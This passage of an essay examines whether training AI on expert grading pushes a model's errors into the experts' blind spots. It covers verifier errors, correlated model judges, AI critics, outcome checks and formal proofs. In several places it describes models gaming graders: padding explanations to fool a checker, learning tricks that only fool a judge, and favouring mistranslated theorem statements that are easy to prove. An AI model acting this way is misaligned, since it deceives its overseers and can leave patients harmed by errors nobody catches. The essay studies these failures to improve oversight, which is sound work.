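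The errors that matter most for expert grading are those that experts confidently approve, because an expert who knows that they are unsure can look something up or decline to give a verdict. Neither experiment isolates these errors. Osooli and colleagues count only cases where the supervisor was unsure, while Yang and colleagues group those cases with ones where the supervisor was confidently wrong.

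More encouragingly, a strong model doesn't always inherit its weak supervisor's errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), strong models learned to answer some questions that their supervisors got wrong, and they improved more when their errors differed from their supervisors' errors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. However, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that knowing a supervisor's errors and how often the two models agree isn't in general enough to predict which errors the strong model will inherit. By the same reasoning, a developer with a complete list of physicians' misconceptions couldn't predict which of them a model will pick up.

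### Errors that survive without spreading

The vault argument shows that errors beyond the graders' knowledge can survive training, but it gives no reason to think training favours them. Training favours these errors over correct answers only if graders approve them more often, and graders who simply can't tell the two apart tend to approve both equally. The translator and the simulator also score equally as long as the graders are right, so which one training produces depends on which is easier for a network to learn. Yue and Vance's small models learned a grader's doubts much more readily than its knowledge, which hints that simulating the grader may be easier. But those models were answering short factual questions, often without knowing the answer.

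The argument also assumes that the model has information the experts lack. If nobody has discovered a drug interaction and no data reveal it, even an honest model will leave it out. The omission would be an error beyond the experts' knowledge, but their grading wouldn't have caused it, and training the model to be more honest wouldn't remove it.

Models can hold information that their answers don't express, at least when researchers train them to. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical tests of the models' internal activity usually recovered the right answer. Ordinary training might not separate what a model knows from what it answers so neatly, and a similar test on Wen and colleagues' wrong programs did little better than chance.

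### Checking an answer and producing one

Experts don't need to know as much as a model to catch its errors if checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a rare disease may take months to diagnose even when a single blood test can confirm it. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, gave the relative ease of checking as one of his main reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He thinks checking is easier in many fields, including alignment research.

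*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls, such as web searches, models needed to find and to check answers to questions that require long searches. Checking took fewer calls in most of the tasks, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder. If this holds for experts too, they could keep supervising models long after the models can do things the experts can't.

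Checking work is sometimes harder than doing it. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, mentions that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than determining whether a scribble is your signature. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line program takes more concentrated effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Reviewers are then tempted to skim, which lets plausible errors through.

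Omissions are another exception. Suppose a patient takes six medicines and an answer warns about one pair of them. A physician can check that warning with one search. To find out whether the answer missed another interacting pair, the physician must check the other 14. The kidney injury in the ibuprofen example involved three drugs together, and six medicines can form 20 groups of three. Checking for omissions is therefore the same work as writing the answer from scratch.

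Writing criteria is also more like producing answers than checking them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this point about language models, which leave out correct alternatives when they list acceptable answers, even though judging a given answer is easier. An expert who would recognise an unusual correct treatment on sight may forget to allow for it in a rubric, and the judge will then mark it wrong.

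Experts can also find ways to see what they previously couldn't. Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and that Johann Galle then observed it through a telescope in 1846. An engineer who can't follow a program can run it, and a physician who doubts a claim can look for the original trial. Sometimes experts can wait for the outcome. If a model predicts which patients will need surgery within a year, hospital records will eventually show how often it was right, even if no surgeon understands the prediction. These results arrive too late to grade the answer in the same training run, but they can help train the next model. They are less useful for judging advice to an individual patient, who may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice.

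A grader who knows different things may help as much as one who knows more. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model to detect another's mistakes. On a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, a checker of the same size from a different model family detected mistakes as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better, presumably because they needed to know facts that the other model didn't. For medical answers, adding a pharmacist might therefore reveal more errors than replacing a good physician with an excellent one.

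### Answers that physicians could not improve

One result from OpenAI's HealthBench might suggest that physicians have already reached the limit of their ability to judge. In 2025, OpenAI asked physicians to write the best answers they could to HealthBench's conversations, and gave some of them models' answers to work from. The physicians improved on answers from models available in September 2024, but when they worked from answers by April 2025 models, their versions scored no better on average than the originals. Current models probably leave even less room for improvement.

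But physicians can judge an answer correctly without improving it, as when they leave a good answer alone. They can also correct serious errors without raising the average score. If they rewrite 50 answers, and fixing serious errors raises 10 of the scores by 20 points each while cutting useful details lowers the other 40 by 5 points each, the average doesn't change.

The score also leaves out any correction that HealthBench's criteria don't cover. The result therefore shows that physicians could no longer raise the average score, but they may still have been able to improve the answers.

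Judging also takes less knowledge than rewriting. A physician who doesn't know the right treatment for a rare disease may still notice that a confident recommendation cites a trial of a different drug, and can reject it without being able to write a better one. Training can use that rejection, provided the model sometimes answers such questions correctly or admits that it doesn't know.

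## How to measure the shift and reduce it

An experiment could show directly whether expert grading moves a model's errors to where experts don't see them. Researchers would train some copies of a model on novices' judgments and others on experts', then count each copy's errors without relying on either group. Wen and colleagues have already worked out much of the method. They used questions with known answers and evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging.

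### The missing experiment

The researchers would need tasks whose answers they can establish without expert opinion, such as programs with a large hidden set of tests, or old medical cases in which a biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis. If a panel of physicians wrote the answer key, any misconception the whole profession shares would count as correct. Some tasks should be within the model's ability and some beyond it, because training seems to leave more hidden errors on the hard ones.

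Novices and experts would judge the same answers from the model before training. The researchers would fit a reward model to each group's judgments and use it to train a separate copy of the model, keeping the questions and number of training steps the same. They would train a third copy with rewards only for truly correct answers, to show what training does when the grader misses no errors. They would need to repeat each training run several times, because identical set-ups can end very differently.

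An off-the-shelf model judge would be a poor substitute for the experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers' and experts' preferences between answers. All three model judges it tested matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

New graders would then judge answers from the untrained model and the trained copies, mixed together and unlabelled. The graders would include novices, experts with a few minutes per answer, and experts with unlimited time and references. Finally, people who don't know which model wrote an answer would sort the errors that graders approved into types fixed in advance, such as wrong doses, missed interactions and invented sources. These types should describe an error's subject as well as its logical form, or they could hide a shift from errors about common warnings to errors about rare drug interactions.

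| Claim | Result that would support it | Invented example, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mix of errors | Experts approve a larger share of the wrong answers after expert training | Experts approve 60 of 300 wrong answers before training and 45 of 90 after |
| Net rise in blind-spot errors | Wrong answers that experts approve become more common among all answers | Experts approve 60 of 300 wrong answers before training and 75 of 90 after |
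| New kinds of error | Experts approve a kind of error that the untrained model practically never makes | 15 invented guideline citations after training, to which the untrained model gives a negligible probability |

These comparisons show what expert training does, but not whether novice training would have been better. If experts approved 75 wrong answers from the expert-trained copy and 80 from the novice-trained one, both kinds of training would have caused a net rise, but hiring experts would still have been the better choice. If the experts with unlimited time rejected 60 of those 75 answers, the blind spot would come mainly from haste. If they rejected only 10, it would come mainly from a lack of knowledge or tools.

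Overall scores could easily miss the shift. *Whose Gold?* reports that expert and crowd labels ranked the models in the same order in both of its data sets, despite large disagreements about individual answers. Mixing the models' answers together gives every model equally alert graders, but in practice graders see mostly the trained model's good answers and may grow careless. A separate group of experts should therefore judge only the expert-trained copy's answers.

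Detecting a rise from 60 to 75 per 1,000 would take roughly 4,400 answers from each model (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). The untrained, novice-trained and expert-trained models would together need 13,200 answers, which experts could grade in 880 hours at four minutes each. At the $400 an hour that recruiters advertise for attorneys, this grading would cost about $350,000. The longer reviews could concentrate on the thousand or so wrong answers that the hurried experts had approved, mixed with some other answers so that the reviewers couldn't guess the earlier verdict. The study would be expensive for a university but not for companies that have spent billions on expert criteria.

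### Why agreement before training is not enough

Checking how well graders judge the untrained model would avoid this expense, but graders who are equally accurate on that model can produce very different trained models. Suppose that 600 of the untrained model's 1,000 answers are correct, and that graders A and B each approve 570 of those and 50 of the 400 wrong answers. Both are right 92% of the time. But A's mistakes are random, while B always approves one particular error, which occurs in 50 answers, and rejects all other errors. After 50 rounds of the selection described earlier, the model trained on A's verdicts makes almost no errors. The model trained on B's verdicts is right 48% of the time, and B now judges only 46% of its answers correctly.

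How widely a grader repeats the same mistake also matters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The trained model was right 97.4% of the time when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, but its accuracy averaged 84.0% when that answer was the same for all 64. The checker's initial false positive rate was no higher in the second case. Across the ten runs, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%.

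A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rejecting a wrong answer to one problem makes the same error less likely on others. This doesn't happen if checkers accept the error on every problem. A misconception that physicians apply to every patient on blood-pressure drugs could therefore do more harm than unrelated mistakes in the same number of cases. It also matters which of the checker's errors are fixed, since two corrections that removed the same number of them led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

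A grader that makes fewer mistakes can produce a worse model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer. When they halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse models, probably because it steadily pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates. Physicians who overlook only excessive caution might have a similar effect.

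Some tests before training are more informative than an agreement rate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why access rules allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can determine exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measured each checker's *selection error*, or how often it ranked the worse of two explanations higher. One checker tested only whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, and its selection error was 21% because it couldn't detect padding. After training, the model scored 0.940 out of 1 on this checker, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features of a request when only three had determined the decision.

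Selection error was not a good enough predictor by itself. A checker that looked only at the decision had a selection error of 50% but did less damage, because it soon gave every answer full marks and the model stopped learning. The researchers also needed to know whether a checker overrated answers and how often it gave full marks. Together, these measures predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The measures could detect the weakness to padding because the test included padded explanations. Developers can also test experts with planted errors, but only with errors that somebody has thought of.

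The developer therefore has to repeat the measurement on the current model's answers, with a grader who doesn't share the training judge's blind spot. Records of what that judge approved can't replace this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes cases where the training records were identical but correctness changed in different ways.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that requires no outside judge. They call it the *self-internalization gap*. At regular intervals during training, they put the rubric for each of 300 questions into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers. They then computed how probable the model found each answer with and without the rubric:

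gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Each log-probability is an average per token, so long answers don't count for more. The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric are less probable without it. If the average were −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, for example, the gap would be −0.3, and a typical token would be about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric. If the model learns tricks that only fool the judge, the gap should stop shrinking, because those tricks don't bring its answers closer to what the rubric asks for.

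In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, even in the weak-judge runs, where the panel's reward had peaked much earlier.

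Stopping at the gap's peak would have had a modest practical benefit. For models of three sizes trained with the weak judge on medical questions, it would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result, because answers lengthened most with the weak judges, where the gap stalled or widened again.

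The gap can't reveal an error that the rubric omits. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although the same panel mostly preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric. The gap also can't reveal a misconception that appears in the model's answers with or without the rubric. It can help a developer decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but it doesn't measure the errors that experts miss.

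### More time and other specialties

More time helps experts catch errors that they know how to find but miss when rushed. If experts take longer to recheck a random sample of the answers they approved in four minutes, the share of approvals they withdraw directly estimates how often they approve answers with such errors. Giving every answer an hour may be a poor use of their time, since 1,000 hours allow 15,000 four-minute verdicts but only 1,000 hour-long ones.

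Graders also need the right information to make use of extra time. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on the judgments of people who had no time limit. Training an AI against that model still made its wrong answers more convincing, but those people didn't have the full passage, so they couldn't check most claims against it however long they took.

A panel helps with errors that one member misses and another catches. If each of three physicians independently misses 30% of errors, all three miss only 2.7%. Suppose instead that all physicians miss the same 20% of errors because of something they all learned, and that each misses another 10% by chance. All three then miss 20.2%, and a hundred physicians would still miss 20%. Adding one pharmacist, who misses 30% of errors for unrelated reasons, would reduce the 20.2% to about 6%.

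The pharmacist's objection has to affect the result, though, and in a majority vote the three physicians would overrule it. A developer could instead reject any answer that any one member objects to, but if each of the four wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, the panel could reject up to 20% of them. Sending disagreements to a longer review would probably be better.

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in model judges. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation ρ between its members' errors:

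effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate (91–93%), but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also came from three companies, so they may be less independent than they look.

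Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but similar training data is an obvious possibility. Physicians also learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so a panel drawn from one specialty could have a similar problem. Still, people seem more independent than models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine model judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones on three sets of language questions, and gives figures of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

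Scientific peer review provides some evidence about real experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers. Two human reviewers' criticisms overlapped by only 3%, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. An additional human reviewer therefore seems to contribute more new criticisms than an additional AI reviewer. But reviewers also choose which points are worth making, so they may have noticed a point they left out.

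### Fresh labels on the current model's answers

Fresh expert labels address the weaknesses of the judge that stands in for the experts. The judge was typically trained on answers from the untrained model, so it may miss errors that became common later. There seems to be no published test of this with human experts, but Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals.

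Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough when the faulty checker had only stopped the model from improving. In a case where the faulty checker destroyed the model's accuracy, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it took a perfect check on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with right answers. That is fine for a harmless habit, such as starting every answer with "Certainly", but it is impossible for a habit like omitting necessary kidney warnings, because the omission itself makes the answer wrong.

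In a run of this size, one step in ten amounts to 12,800 answers, which would take experts about 850 hours to check at four minutes each. Experts, unlike a perfect checker, would miss some kinds of errors. Training on their verdicts would also select more directly for those errors, so the developer should keep some experts out of training and use them only for audits.

### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible errors in an answer before a person judges it. This should help most with errors that experts overlook but would recognise once pointed out. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a study by McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which critics found more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic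 did this less often than a critic alone.

Several critics together can find more errors than one critic alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model found 71.6% of the inserted errors, and all the models together found 83.3%.

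One model can also act as several critics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had an open model check proofs using 12 sets of instructions. One set, for example, instructed it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. The model identified 137 of 140 errors with the 12 sets combined, and 108 with the strictest set alone. But with some sets it wrongly rejected as many as 37% of correct proofs. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Someone still has to decide which of the critics' objections are right.

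How a critic presents its findings affects how well people use them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study in which an AI system fact-checked 1,918 sentences and passed the 280 it was least sure about to people. The system alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the uncertain cases, and to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the system had found. Showing people the system's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. The participants weren't specialists, so experts might respond differently.

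Experts can miss a critic's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught only 44% of the errors the researchers had planted. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), by contrast, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

Critics probably miss omissions, as Litvak's results suggest, and errors that take detailed knowledge of a small field to catch. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often misunderstood a subfield's methods, though about a quarter of their points were ones no human reviewer had made. None of these tests used errors that training had selected to get past the critic. If a critic influences the reward, training will favor errors that both the critic and the experts miss.

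### Judging by later outcomes

Outcomes can expose bad advice that experts approved, but may take years to arrive. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and Liu, 2025) therefore showed evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before asking for their feedback. Models trained on this feedback consistently did better than ordinary RLHF models on tests of truthfulness and invented facts. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, the method can help even if the AI itself predicts the consequences.

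For the ibuprofen answer, a simulation might show the patient's kidneys failing, which any physician would notice. But if the simulator lacked information about the interaction, it would show only that the patient's knee hurt less. Simulated outcomes can therefore remind graders of consequences they overlooked, but graders can't rely on them to reveal consequences that nobody has discovered.

Real outcomes include undiscovered effects, but detecting them takes many cases. Suppose 2% of patients who follow some advice suffer a kidney injury, compared with 0.5% of similar patients who don't follow it. A hospital would have to follow about 860 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for common advice, but not for an answer tailored to one patient with six medicines.

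### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a grader can come close to having no blind spot for faulty reasoning. If a proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step against the rules of logic. The check has practically no time limit, and polished writing doesn't affect the result.

The formal statement being proved can still differ from the one mathematicians meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians assume that the natural numbers start at 1 here. If the formal version allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and an AI could produce a formally certified proof, valid at every step, that the theorem is false.

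This is an extreme change in the mix of errors, because every remaining error is one the checker can't detect. It is also a great improvement, since a specialist can check a short statement and its definitions much more carefully than a hundred pages of argument. The method protects best when people write the formal statement before the model starts. If the model writes the statement itself and can't prove the intended theorem, training will favour mistranslations that are easy to prove. Klowden and Tao also mention a theoretical risk of someone subtly altering the definitions in a widely used library, which would change what a statement means without changing how it reads.

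AI companies have begun to release important results with machine-checked proofs. As early as 2024, a formal check confirmed solutions by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, although Klowden and Tao note that the solutions contained many redundant or inexplicable steps. Mathematicians can still help by proving such a result again in ordinary language, because they would probably notice if the formal statement did not match the intended result.

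Most questions that developers hire experts for cannot be fully stated in formal terms. A program can check the arithmetic in a dose calculation, but a physician still has to judge whether the patient should take the drug.
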